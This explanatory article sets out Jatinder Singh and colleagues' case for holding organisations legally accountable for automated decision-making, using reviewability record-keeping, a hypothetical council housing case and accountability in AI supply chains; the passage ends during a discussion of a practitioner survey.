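# Jatinder Singh on regulating AI through law rather than ethics principles

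## Who is Jatinder Singh, and what does he want the law to do?

Jatinder (Jat) Singh is a computer scientist who studies how to hold organisations to account for the automated systems they build and use. He leads the Compliant and Accountable Systems group, which spans the University of Cambridge and the Ruhr region of Germany. With the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe and other co-authors, Singh has argued that published principles such as transparency achieve little until someone can enforce them. They want enforceable duties on the organisations behind a system, backed by records good enough for a court, regulator or other overseer to see what happened and act on it.

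The systems at issue make decisions about people, or supply information that an official or manager uses to decide. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call this automated decision-making (ADM) in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* and point to its use in welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment.

Singh came to the subject from engineering. The University of Cambridge's *Jat Singh* page lists him as a professor at the University of Duisburg-Essen, in the Research Centre for Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC-Trust), and a research professor in Cambridge's computer science department. His doctorate was in distributed systems and security, and he has also "studied some law". Before and alongside academia, he worked for IT companies, ran a medical IT start-up and consulted, mostly on health and judicial systems, where governance requirements were already strict. He has also worked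 with the kinds of bodies he writes about. He has served on advisory councils for regulators and government, according to *Jatinder Singh*, a short biography from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has funded one of his projects, on data leaking from consumer devices.

Much of the legal expertise comes from Singh's colleagues. Cobbe works on the regulation of new technologies. Heleen Janssen, another co-author, was a policy adviser and legislator in the Dutch Ministry of the Interior from 2004 to 2018, according to the Compliant and Accountable Systems group's team page. In January 2026 the group added Rachel Griffin, whose doctorate was on EU platform regulation, according to RC Trust's *shaping fair digital rules* (2026).

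### The ethics documents

From about 2016 to 2020, institutes, professional bodies, parliaments and expert groups published many lists of values for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, issued the Asilomar Principles in 2017. A process led by the Université de Montréal produced the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In 2019 the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission published its own guidelines.

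In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) went through these and many others to work out what the recurring terms mean. The Montreal text describes its principles as "points on a moral compass". It calls for respect for people's autonomy, but does not specifically define autonomy or include any means of enforcement.

Statements of this kind are ethics principles, which are published values that no court or regulator can enforce as they stand. Soft law consists of guidance, codes and standards from public bodies, which influence conduct but are not binding by themselves. An enforceable legal obligation comes from statute, regulation or case law, and a breach can lead to a remedy, an order or a penalty. Transparency exists in all three forms, so it is a good example of how they differ.

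Sets of AI principles define transparency differently. The Asilomar principles include it in a culture that AI researchers and developers should foster among themselves. The Montreal Declaration extends it to access to source code. The IEEE says the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable", while the US Department of Defense had in mind openness that lowers the chance of misperception and accidents. A lender could satisfy the Montreal Declaration by publishing its code and still leave a rejected applicant without knowing why they were rejected. Williams and colleagues cite the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and others, who argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process was fair.

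The soft-law version dates from 2020, when the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. It describes transparency as "being clear, open, and honest with people", which sounds no firmer than Montreal, but the rest is more practical. It separates explanations of the process (how an organisation designs, deploys and governs a system) from explanations of the outcome in a particular case. It also sets out six types of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, the people responsible for the system and the data that went into the result. Ignoring the guidance is not in itself illegal, but it is risky because the ICO also enforces the data protection law behind it.

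That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in 2016. The UK kept its own version after Brexit. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations that make certain automated decisions about people to give those people "meaningful information about the logic involved". A person who doesn't get this information can complain to a regulator or go to court.

The law's wording is hardly more exact than that of the ethics principles. Scholars have argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of their own case or only to a general description of the system. But a legal rule gives someone the authority to settle the argument, and an organisation that gets it wrong faces consequences.

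The duty also applies to fewer cases than the principles do. The GDPR reserves its stricter rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Cobbe and colleagues define ADM more broadly, including systems that only inform a human decision-maker, whatever the effects. A bank whose staff use a machine's score to make the final decision on each loan is doing ADM by this definition, but may well fall outside the GDPR's stricter rules. Moving from principles to law can therefore make the requirements binding but narrower, unless legislators write the duty broadly.

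### Bovens's model of accountability

In everyday use, "accountable" can mean little more than well-behaved. The political scientist Mark Bovens called this sense accountability as a virtue and distinguished it from accountability as a mechanism. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the second sense, as do the group's other main papers on the subject.

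The mechanism has four parts. An *actor*, such as a software developer, must explain its conduct. It gives this explanation, the *account*, to a *forum*, such as a regulator. The forum assesses the account and may impose *consequences*, such as a fine or an order to change the design. The phrase "accountable AI" therefore seems confused, because a model cannot owe anyone an explanation or pay a penalty, though the organisation responsible for it can. Cobbe and colleagues complain that some technical research treats accountability as a feature to build into software, and so overlooks the people who should answer for it.

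Three cases that Cobbe, Lee and Singh mention in the 2021 paper show why all four parts matter. Regulators investigated the Apple Card algorithm after complaints that it gave men higher credit limits than women, so that case had an actor and a forum able to demand an account. Amazon reportedly shut down a recruiting algorithm because it discriminated against women, which was a consequence of a sort, though one the company imposed on itself. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because the system came from a third party and counted as protected intellectual property, which left no account for a forum to judge.

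The same paper takes from Bovens at least five kinds of accountability relationship:

- political, to elected representatives
- legal, to courts
- administrative, to auditors and regulators
- professional, to peers
- social, to civil society and individuals

Only some of these work through law, so the model alone does not justify legislation. A company ethics board with the power to stop a product launch would also fit it. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Accountability Capture*, where they count rules that an organisation imposes on itself, such as an internal code of conduct, among accountability regimes. A declaration with no forum attached does not fit the model at all. Preferring courts and regulators to an in-house board requires a further argument about which forums an organisation cannot overrule or disband when the answers become inconvenient.

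### The texts and their authors

The position is spread over papers for computing conferences, law journals and policy journals. The main ones, most of which appear on the University of Cambridge's list of Cobbe's publications, are these:

- **2018:** *Decision Provenance*, by Singh, Cobbe and Chris Norval, on using records of data flow to make systems accountable.
- **2020:** *Centering the Law in the Digital State*, in which Cobbe, Seng Ah Lee and colleagues (2020), Singh and Janssen among them, warn that governments chasing savings through ADM are losing the rule of law along the way.
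- **2021:** *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, by Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Singh, which sets out "reviewability", a scheme for keeping records across the whole decision-making process.
- **2021:** *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, by Cobbe and Singh, on the legal responsibilities that arise when companies offer AI to others as a cloud service.
- **2022:** *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, by Rebecca Williams, an Oxford legal scholar, and nine others including Cobbe and Singh, on turning aspirations into enforceable requirements.
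- **2023:** *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, by Cobbe, Michael Veale and Singh, on systems that several organisations produce between them.
- **2025:** *Accountability Capture*, by Shreya Chappidi, Cobbe, Norval, Anjali Mazumder and Singh, which uses a survey of 100 practitioners to examine the side effects of record-keeping.

The case for law over principles is a joint position, since every text on the list has at least two authors. Singh's name comes first only on the 2018 paper about data flow, and Cobbe's comes first on four of the others. Author order is weak evidence of who thought of what, because computing papers often list the head of the group last, and Singh was the corresponding author of the 2022 article. Still, the legal side of the project owes a lot to Cobbe, who in 2019 had already published a sole-authored article on judicial review of automated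 decisions in the public sector. (In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body's decision was lawful.)

The texts also differ in how much law they call for, and none contains a draft bill. Williams and colleagues call for enforceable requirements throughout. The 2021 paper on reviewability borrows its view of decision-making from English administrative law, the law on how public bodies decide, but expressly declines to argue that companies should meet public-sector standards. The 2023 paper aims to get researchers to look beyond the single organisation, and makes no concrete technical or organisational proposals.

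### Singh in his own words

When Singh speaks for himself, he talks more about making systems fit the law than about making new law. In a first-person profile, RC Trust's *Prof. Jat Singh*, he describes his group's work as finding ways to design and deploy technology that fits with "legal and regulatory concerns". He also wants to ground policy discussions in "technical realities".

*Tech Regulation Readiness*, the abstract of a talk by Singh to practitioners, comes closest to giving his view on how legal duties relate to voluntary good practice. According to the abstract, AI regulations differ by field but generally require some form of risk management. Doing it well may help a developer meet legal obligations and also encourage a more responsible approach, "thereby leading to better innovation". The abstract offers no evidence for the claim about innovation. But it suggests Singh sees compliance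 and responsible practice as supporting each other, which is a milder view than "principles don't work".

Singh and Cobbe took a sharper line on voluntary measures in *Algorithms, competition and consumer harm* (2021), a letter from the Compliant and Accountable Systems research group that they both signed. It responded to a request from the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, for information on harms from algorithms. They told the regulator that it and its counterparts had an opportunity to "push for broader forms of transparency", covering the human and organisational processes around a system as well as the technology. They also warned about fairness toolkits, software meant to help developers find and reduce bias. Some practitioners in the group's research worried that these tools create false confidence in flawed algorithms, but Singh and Cobbe expected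 organisations to point to them anyway as proof that they had dealt with bias properly.

The two were interviewed together in the University of Cambridge's *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (2023). Singh said that a product may combine components from many companies, each of which sees a different part of the chain, so none can easily judge whether a dataset or service suits its purpose. He wanted a better understanding of how responsibility is spread along the chain, so that "specific responsibilities can be identified", and he mentioned power dynamics as the broader issue.

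The interviewer then asked how to make sure that AI serves society. Singh answered that people need to know more about who builds, runs and scrutinises these systems, and how those parties deal with one another. The explicit call for law in the interview came from Cobbe, who pointed to the small number of companies able to develop the technology and said "we need to consider legal interventions". Singh's answers don't conflict with this, and the two may have divided the questions by discipline.

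## Why do Singh and his co-authors think ethics principles are not enough?

The argument is spread over several papers, and it has four steps:

1. Governments are losing the rule of law as they automate, as Cobbe and colleagues warned in 2020.
2. Administrative law still binds a public body that hands decisions to a machine. This is the starting point of Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019).
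3. Ethics principles are too vague to tell anyone what to do, according to Williams and colleagues.
4. Even a precise principle has little effect unless someone can call an organisation to account for ignoring it. Williams and colleagues make this the centre of their 2022 article.

The preference for courts and regulators over other forums needs a further step, and that is where it is easiest to disagree.

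### Is automation weakening the rule of law?

The rule of law means, roughly, that a government must act under published rules that courts can enforce against it. For example, an official who stops someone's benefits must be able to point to a legal power to do so. Singh and his co-authors thought that "fundamental principles of good government" were disappearing too. Their 2020 article appeared in *Computer*, an IEEE magazine for computing professionals, so the warning went to people who might build such systems.

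This can happen without anyone deciding on it. FEPS, a Brussels think tank close to Europe's social democrats, has reviewed a book on the subject by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. In her account, the erosion is gradual and hidden in code. IT staff make technical choices that look harmless but change how the state treats people. A hypothetical example is a default setting that treats a missing document as a refusal. According to the review, even countries with excellent scores for democracy, such as the Netherlands, are at risk.

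Monika Zalnieriute and co-authors reached a more mixed conclusion in *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making*, that automation can strengthen rule-of-law values as well as weaken them. They looked at systems in a range of countries, including some that follow pre-programmed rules and others that infer rules from historic data. A program that calculates pensions by a fixed formula treats identical claims identically, whereas different officials might decide them differently. A model that predicts fraud from old cases may treat two similar people differently for reasons nobody can state. The 2020 warning is therefore more convincing for some systems than for others, and it is a better criticism of how governments automate than of automation itself.

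### What the law already requires of public bodies

Cobbe wrote the 2019 article because there was "no clear understanding" of how English administrative law would apply to machine learning in the public sector. The law does apply, since a public body keeps its legal duties whatever tools it uses. Three long-established grounds of judicial review show how those duties can apply to automated decision-making.

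A decision-maker must consider the factors that the law makes relevant and ignore those it makes irrelevant. Suppose a council ranks housing applicants with a model trained on past allocations, and the model gives weight to something that housing law excludes. An applicant could challenge the ranking, and saying that it didn't know what the model had learned would not help the council.

An official who has discretion must use it. English lawyers say an official "fetters" their discretion when they apply a policy so rigidly that nobody with an unusual case can get a hearing. A caseworker who accepts every score the computer produces has arguably fettered their discretion, even if a human signs each letter.

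The third ground is procedural fairness. People usually need to know enough of the case against them to answer it, and reasons help them do so. Williams and colleagues quote a 1994 judgment in which Mr Justice Sedley said that giving reasons can concentrate the decision-maker's mind and "alert the recipient to a justiciable flaw in the process", meaning an error that a court could rule on. But the claimant, a dental institute unhappy with a funding council's rating of its research, lost the case. English law has no general duty to give reasons, so a person can have a right to a fair procedure without being told why the decision went against them.

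A claimant who wins a judicial review can get a court order cancelling the decision, which no declaration of principles offers, but getting that far is difficult. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, considers judicial review "not well-suited to scrutinising decisions made using ADM" (automated decision-making), as quoted by Local Government Lawyer. The Commission also points out that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and that no specific legal framework covers the state's use of ADM. Public authorities are unsure how the rules for officials apply to machines, according to Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* (2025). Judicial review also depends on someone suspecting that a decision was unlawful and going to court, and if a faulty model scores 10,000 people slightly too low, most of them will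 never suspect anything.

This objection seriously weakens the claim that existing law is enough. It gives much less support to ethics principles, because a weakness in judicial review is a reason to improve the law, and the Commission has taken on automated decision-making as a project. The group proposed reviewability as its own response, to give courts and others better evidence.

Administrative law mainly covers public bodies, so the first two steps of the argument have little bearing on a bank or a private employer. For them, the case for law has to rest on other legislation, such as data protection and discrimination law, and on the two steps that Williams and colleagues supply.

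### Vague principles and slow laws

Under the Montreal Declaration, anyone who develops or uses AI "must" respect people's autonomy. The wording is as firm as a statute's, but autonomy is not defined and nobody is appointed to decide whether it has been respected. A shopping site might use AI to work out when each customer is most likely to buy on impulse, and its owners could still sign the Declaration in good faith without changing anything.

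Williams and colleagues respond by trying to make the vague terms precise. They found that policy documents use several words for one idea and one word for several ideas, so they put the main terms in order, each building on the ones before:

- Transparency means that relevant information about a system is available.
- Interpretability means that people can understand it.
- Explainability means that the operator selects from it and gives a meaningful account to a particular audience.
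- Reviewability means that the person checking the system can get the information they need.

Singh and his co-authors call it "push" when the operator offers information and "pull" when an outsider asks for it. The distinction matters because an operator who writes the explanation can leave out embarrassing details.

Vague principles can also displace more exact rules that already exist. Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Ben Wagner, who works on technology policy, give an example in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (2021). In December 2018 the European Commission's expert group published draft guidelines that started from fundamental rights and ended with five principles, including "do good" and "do no harm". "Do good" lacks the legal meaning that a right such as freedom of expression has. Delacroix and Wagner worry that engineers will prefer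 the simple principles because they are easier to encode, and that the rights will be lost in the process.

Delacroix and Wagner don't think much of the usual defence of principles, which is that law is too slow for an industry that updates its products every few weeks. In their view, praise for the flexibility of ethics often hides an unwillingness to deal with a difficult policy question. They complain that the public has been encouraged to think about versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whom a driverless car should hit, when it could have been asking why Uber was allowed to put poorly developed self-driving systems on public roads.

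That reply concerns motives, and a law can be out of date even if its critics are self-interested. A better reply, though Williams and colleagues don't make it, is that some legal duties are slow to go out of date because they are general. The rule against taking irrelevant considerations into account is much older than machine learning and covers it without amendment. Written principles can also go out of date, and Delacroix and Wagner warn of a "fossilised list of principles" that loses touch with events.

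But this reply raises a problem for the 2022 article, which calls for specific requirements. The more exactly legislators describe a technology, the sooner they will have to amend the description. They can ease the problem by putting a general duty in statute and leaving the detail to guidance that a regulator can revise, such as the ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions. This doesn't help when there is no general duty, or when a case takes so long that the company has replaced the system before the judgment.

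### Who is accountable, to whom and for what?

Williams and colleagues argue that even precise principles would do little on their own, because it is hard to see how a duty to be transparent has any practical effect if nobody answers for breaching it. Knowing who will judge a system, and by what standard, also makes it clear what information they need, since an engineer's log that satisfies a manager might confuse a jury.

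To work this out for a particular case, the authors take five questions from Bovens and his co-authors (who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards and why) and add a sixth, how. They start with why, because the purpose affects all the other answers. Here are the questions applied to three of their examples:

| Question | Claim for compensation | Election | Inquiry inside a company |
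|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | To compensate victims and encourage care | To change the law | To find out what happened and what to do about it |
| How? | Through the courts | Through the political system | Through management or professional discipline |
| Who? | Those who caused the harm | Elected representatives | Those who designed or deployed the system |
| To whom? | The people harmed | Voters | People higher up in the organisation |
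| For what? | The harm | Promises they made | The system's failure |
| By which standards? | Negligence | Public opinion | Proper functioning, compliance and oversight |

Only the first column involves a court, so the article makes a stronger case for enforcement than for *legal* enforcement. Its authors also mention the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who argues that some settings need sanctions and others can rely more on choosing trustworthy people.

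In-house forums can be short-lived. Delacroix and Wagner recount that Google dissolved an AI ethics board little more than a week after setting it up. Staff and the public had criticised the board's membership and remit, so Google wasn't necessarily escaping scrutiny, but it could not have dissolved a court. Williams and colleagues don't draw this comparison, though they would need something like it to argue from accountability to law.

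Some people still defend internal controls. In the book *Combatting the Code*, the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng compares four kinds of legal challenge to automated government decisions: judicial review for rationality, discrimination claims, data protection and freedom of information. Ng proposes a framework that puts more emphasis on managerial controls inside government agencies, according to AUSPUBLAW, an Australian public law blog. Managers can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, while courts mostly act afterwards. But a manager who wants the system to succeed is a poor judge of it, so it makes sense to have legal challenges as well.

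Another worry is that enforcement will punish the wrong person. When a complex system fails, the person nearest to it gets the blame, though they may have had little control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A driver supervising an automated car, for example, could be blamed for the car's failure. Williams and colleagues reply that this problem comes from misplaced liability, and that better transparency and explanation would help to correct it. This is plausible, but it assumes that the information exists and that the organisation holding it will disclose it. They themselves list trade secrets, old code that nobody can reconstruct and the complexity of the systems among the obstacles.

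### Can a profession police itself?

Delacroix and Wagner offer the most developed alternative to choosing between ethics and law. They object to the idea that a gain for one is a loss for the other. For them, ethics is the open question of how we should live, which no list of principles can settle. They want ethics to be the law's "critical best friend", a way to question legal rules and help improve them.

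Delacroix and Wagner take British medicine as their model. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Because the court in effect takes its standard from the profession, critics complained that the test let medical ethics take over from medical law. The test no longer governs what doctors must tell patients about risk. Meanwhile the profession's own rules grew more demanding. Until 1995 the guidance from the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, was mainly a list of misbehaviour for which a doctor could lose their registration. After that it set out what good practice requires. Delacroix and Wagner also want lay people involved, as in the tribunals that review detention under mental health law.

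This objection is good against the view that ethics is useless, but much weaker against the claim that ethics needs enforcement, because the General Medical Council can end a doctor's career. Delacroix and Wagner make the same point. They found that the codes of the IEEE and of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another large professional body, did not specify meaningful consequences for members who break them. The ACM's code describes violations as "inconsistent with membership" but doesn't make clear whether the ACM will expel anyone. Delacroix and Wagner conclude that if professional bodies won't impose sanctions, the responsibility falls to the state. They also say that strong professional bodies depend on robust regulation from above.

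Another difference from medicine is that most people who write software need no licence. In June 2019 Quebec's government proposed Bill 29, which would have extended engineering licensing to some computer systems. Engineering bodies welcomed the bill, but a coalition that included Microsoft and the AI company Element AI lobbied against it. Delacroix and Wagner liked the approach but thought the bill's wording could cover almost any computing system. They suggested starting with a few high-risk uses, such as data-intensive tools for election campaigns. Developers who answer to no licensing body have little to lose by ignoring an ethics code, so the medical model would need legislation of this kind to work.

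### Is "law rather than ethics" a fair label?

The description "law rather than ethics principles" fits the 2020 article reasonably well, since its title puts law at the centre, but it doesn't fit the 2022 one. Williams and colleagues keep every concept they examine and want to make each one enforceable. They also say that transparency and the other concepts are valuable in themselves. They borrow a distinction from administrative lawyers, who give two kinds of reason for fair procedures. The instrumental reason is that fair procedures lead to better decisions. The "dignitarian" reason is that consulting people about what happens to them treats them as persons, even when it makes no difference to the result. This second reason is an ethical argument that would hold even if there were no courts.

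The article also openly leaves some choices to ethics. It treats whether to aim for compensation or punishment as a question to decide on "broader moral, economic, political, or other grounds".

Singh's own work doesn't fit the label either. His University of Cambridge page lists projects on making the Internet of Things legally compliant, on fairness in machine learning and, earlier, on ethics and governance. His master's course there aims for systems that are more compliant, support accountability and are "generally better for society", which suggests that compliance isn't its only aim.

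A more accurate label would be "ethics with enforcement, usually by law". Findlay (2020), in *Ethics, Rule of Law and Pandemic Responses*, reached a similar position after looking at public distrust of surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic. He proposed compliance with the rule of law as a "parallel and supportive" direction alongside ethics. He thought regimes based on principles would not have enough legitimacy without public participation and legal remedies.

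### Conduct that is lawful but wrong

Law usually sets a minimum. The ethics chapter of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) opens with the point that a system can comply with every rule "and still be wrong". The chapter lists the choice between mathematically incompatible definitions of fairness as one of the questions the law leaves to judgement.

Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applicants who are likely to default. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. In both groups, the model correctly flags 80% of those who would default and wrongly flags 20% of those who would repay. In the first group it flags 40 defaulters and 10 good customers, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In the second it flags 16 of each, so a flag is right only half the time. The lender can make flags equally reliable in both groups, but only by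 letting the error rates differ. UK equality legislation doesn't specify which of these measures a lender should equalise, so someone has to choose. The lender could keep perfect records of that choice and many people could still think it unfair.

One reply is that law can use moral language too. The GDPR requires organisations to process personal data "fairly", which lets a regulator or court consider conduct that no detailed rule forbids. This narrows the gap between what is lawful and what is right, but doesn't close it. Williams and colleagues don't make this argument, which is an inference from how the law works.

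Holding AI to the law doesn't help when the law itself is unjust. If a benefits rule is clear, validly enacted and cruel, and a system applies it without error, the department could explain every decision and would probably win in court, because judicial review tests whether a decision is lawful. The best answer in the 2022 article, from the political column of the table, is that voters can hold their representatives to account and get the law changed. But voters need some standard other than the law to judge it by, and Delacroix and Wagner give that role to ethics.

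The problem extends beyond cruel laws. In June 2025 Civil Service World published a warning that the UK's data bill would "quietly water down" existing limits on which decisions public bodies can fully automate. Someone who thinks those limits should stay can't make the case just by citing them, and has to argue that weakening them is wrong.

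## What would organisations have to do to be legally accountable?

Anyone who challenges an automated decision needs evidence, and the organisation that made the decision holds most of it. Under reviewability, the group's record-keeping scheme, that organisation keeps records from the first discussion of a system to the last complaint about it, so that an overseer can check both individual decisions and how the system works in general.

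Suppose a council offers housing support to people who can't afford a deposit. A model scores applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to keep a tenancy, and officers normally refuse anyone below 40. Dana has left a violent partner and lived at five addresses in two years. She scores 34, and an officer refuses her.

### Why isn't it enough to explain the model?

Software can often estimate which facts did most to lower a score. Suppose it estimates that Dana's changes of address lowered her score by 20 points. That is useful to her, but a judge would want to know whether housing law allows the council to count those moves against her, who decided that they should count, and whether the officer could have ignored the score. The answers depend on what people at the council did, so analysing the model won't provide them.

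Cobbe and colleagues made this argument in their 2021 paper. Problems often begin outside the model, for example with an organisation's purpose in using it or a designer's bad assumption. Judicial review is also mostly about how a public body reached its decision, and much less about whether the decision was right. To check whether the council relied on irrelevant facts, a judge could look at the factors the designers chose, the training data and what staff entered about Dana, without following the model's mathematics.

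This is a little optimistic, because a list of factors may not reveal that a model is using one fact as a proxy for another, such as postcode for ethnicity. Someone would have to test how the model behaves to find out. Cobbe and colleagues know about proxies, and they treat explanations as one kind of record among many.

They also object that explanations leave it to the person affected to understand and challenge a model. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, add that explanations can misplace blame. If the council tells Dana that fewer moves would have raised her score, people may think the result was up to her. They may also blame the machine, because the explanation makes it seem to have reasons of its own. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as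 much as they blamed human judges. They also argue that developers could use this to escape responsibility, though this is not an experimental finding. They too defend binding regulation.

Some evidence is missing because it never occurred to staff that anyone would need it, so they didn't record it. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". The council might store every score for years but have no note of why the cut-off is 40.

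### What would the council record?

The framework divides the process into four stages and twelve steps. Some systems skip steps, and staff may go back and forth between them. For the council, the records might look like this:

| Stage | Step | Record | Legal question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition | Committee paper on the system's purpose | Does the council have the power to use a score for this? |
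| | Impact assessment | Equality and privacy assessments | Did the council consider discrimination before it went ahead? |
| | Procurement | Contract and checks on the supplier | Can the council get the information a court may want? |
| Model building | Data collection | Source of the past cases | Did the model learn from wrong or unlawful decisions? |
| | Pre-processing | Reasons for choosing each factor | Are the factors relevant under housing law? |
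| | Training | Methods, settings and rejected versions | How did each factor come to affect the score? |
| | Testing | Error rates for different groups | Does the system discriminate? |
| Decision-making | Deployment | Staff manual and training | Are officers free to depart from the score? |
| | Use | Log of the data, the score and the officer's actions | Were the facts right, and did the officer really decide? |
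| | Consequences | Refusal letter and later appeals | Did Dana learn enough to challenge the refusal? |
| Investigation | Audit | Findings and repairs | Did the council know about a fault and carry on? |
| | Disclosure | What the council released, to whom and when | Did it hand over everything it had to? |

Dana's lawyer would probably start with the log of her case, which shows that the officer confirmed the refusal nine seconds after opening her file. According to the manual, officers should read the whole file and ignore the score if there is good reason. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. If the same officer agreed with the previous 300 scores, Dana can argue that the council was applying its cut-off as a rigid rule. This wouldn't prove her case, since the officer may have had good reason to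 agree each time.

The lawyer then learns from a pre-processing note that, because the council had no reliable data on failed tenancies, the developers used changes of address instead. According to the testing record, they measured overall accuracy but never measured it separately for people fleeing violence. The nine-second refusal might be one officer's failing, but the use of address changes affects everyone with a history like Dana's, and the council may have to reopen their cases too.

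*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that technical records often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why. The approver's name could matter more to a court than any of the model's settings.

### What makes a record useful?

Cobbe and colleagues advise against trying to keep everything. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, and all four depend on who will use them. A judge hearing Dana's case needs the data that council staff entered about her. A regulator examining the whole system needs refusal rates across thousands of people and has little use for one applicant's file.

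They use "accurate" to mean correct, complete and representative. If the council logs the cases in which officers overruled the model but not those in which they accepted its output, every entry could be true and the officers would still look more independent than they are. Comprehensibility depends on volume as well as jargon. An organisation that hands over 40,000 pages can hide an embarrassing memo among them, or overwhelm the reader unintentionally.

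Proportionality is the hardest of the four to judge. Dana's file contains her address and the name of the man she left, so a leak could put her in danger. The police or other agencies may also want the data for their own purposes. But deleting records can make later checks impossible. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force whose facial recognition system deleted the images of people it didn't recognise. This protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

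The 2021 paper leaves most such choices to the organisation, with help from standards and regulators. It doesn't test the framework on a working system, so it provides no evidence of what the records would cost or whether judges would find them useful. A law based on the framework would need to set minimum record-keeping requirements, because a council that expects to be sued has a reason to decide that keeping damaging records would be disproportionate.

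### What if someone else built the system?

The council would probably have bought the scoring tool, so it may not be able to obtain all twelve records in the table. Suppose a software company built the tool on a language model from a large AI developer, runs it on a third company's cloud and gets address histories from a data broker. The model-building records would then belong to other organisations, some of which the council may never have heard of.

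Cobbe and colleagues examined this problem in their 2023 paper on algorithmic supply chains, the sets of organisations whose data, models and services combine to produce one working system. An organisation usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those firms deal with. The "accountability horizon" is the limit of that knowledge. The council knows the software company and possibly the AI developer, but not where the broker got its data.

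The AI developer has the opposite problem, since it may not know that anyone is using its model to refuse housing support. To assess the risks well, someone would need to know both how the developer built the model and how the council uses it, and perhaps nobody does. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that regulating these systems through risk management is "arguably not appropriate". That seems too strong, because the law could make the developer and the council share what they know, though this wouldn't help with uses that neither foresaw. Singh was more hopeful about risk management in the abstract of his talk to practitioners.

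The horizon also undermines reviewability. A record is relevant if it meets the needs of the people who will ask for it, but the broker doesn't know that a judge in a housing case may later want to see its sources. The 2023 paper notes this difficulty but doesn't solve it.

Another example is the "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that companies often give a language model and that the user doesn't see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions and see only those. If the software company told the model to treat gaps in an address history as suspicious, the council couldn't find the reason for Dana's score by reading its own instructions.

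Sometimes no single part is at fault. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a 2026 conference paper by Neumann and Singh, describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines, another firm's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response. The result is a formal report about a moment of stress. An auditor who tested each component separately could miss the problem, so Neumann and Singh want audits to cover how components interact. They expect AI agents, which can choose their own tools while they work, to make chains less predictable. The council might then need a new record of the chain for every decision.

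Contracts could solve part of this. The 2021 paper recommends arrangements that let a customer audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information. A large council might get such a clause, but a small charity that buys the same service online probably won't because, as the 2023 paper describes, the big providers offer non-negotiable standard terms. They reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and they disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. This imbalance in bargaining power is the strongest argument for legislation in the group's work on supply chains, because Parliament can impose a duty that an AI developer would never have agreed to in a contract.

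Legislators would still have to divide responsibility between organisations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing it according to what each organisation contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. A developer could reduce its duties by deliberately not finding out what its customers do, so the test of knowledge would have to be based on what the developer ought to have known.

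Another option is strict liability, under which an organisation pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. The 2023 paper's review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that people have already called for strict liability because it is hard to assign blame among many contributors. Dana might get compensation without proving who made the mistake, but the council would still need the records to find out which part of the system to fix.

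Cobbe and colleagues suggest several ways to help organisations see further along the supply chain, including software that tracks data between organisations and "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. They admit that the checks reveal only a step or two of the chain. Researchers can trace some of the rest from public documents. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 of them to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations. But public documents leave out private deals, and a map of the industry wouldn't show Dana which firms handled her data. A regulator with the power to demand contracts and logs could find out.

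### What happens when people know that someone is keeping records?

Record-keeping also changes the work it records. Chappidi and colleagues named this effect "accountability capture" in October 2025. They built on Philip Agre's 1993 account of how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it.

The council's officers could go through all five phases of Agre's account. Managers first break a housing decision into parts (analysis). They turn the parts into a fixed sequence, with a menu of permitted reasons for refusal (articulation), and require officers to follow it (imposition). Software logs each choice, and officers begin to work with the log in mind (instrumentation). Managers then study the results and find new uses for them, such as ranking staff by speed (elaboration). An officer whose real reason isn't on the menu picks the nearest one, so the file looks complete but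 records the wrong reason.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners in 21 countries to see how much of this happens in practice. They recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and selected those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems.

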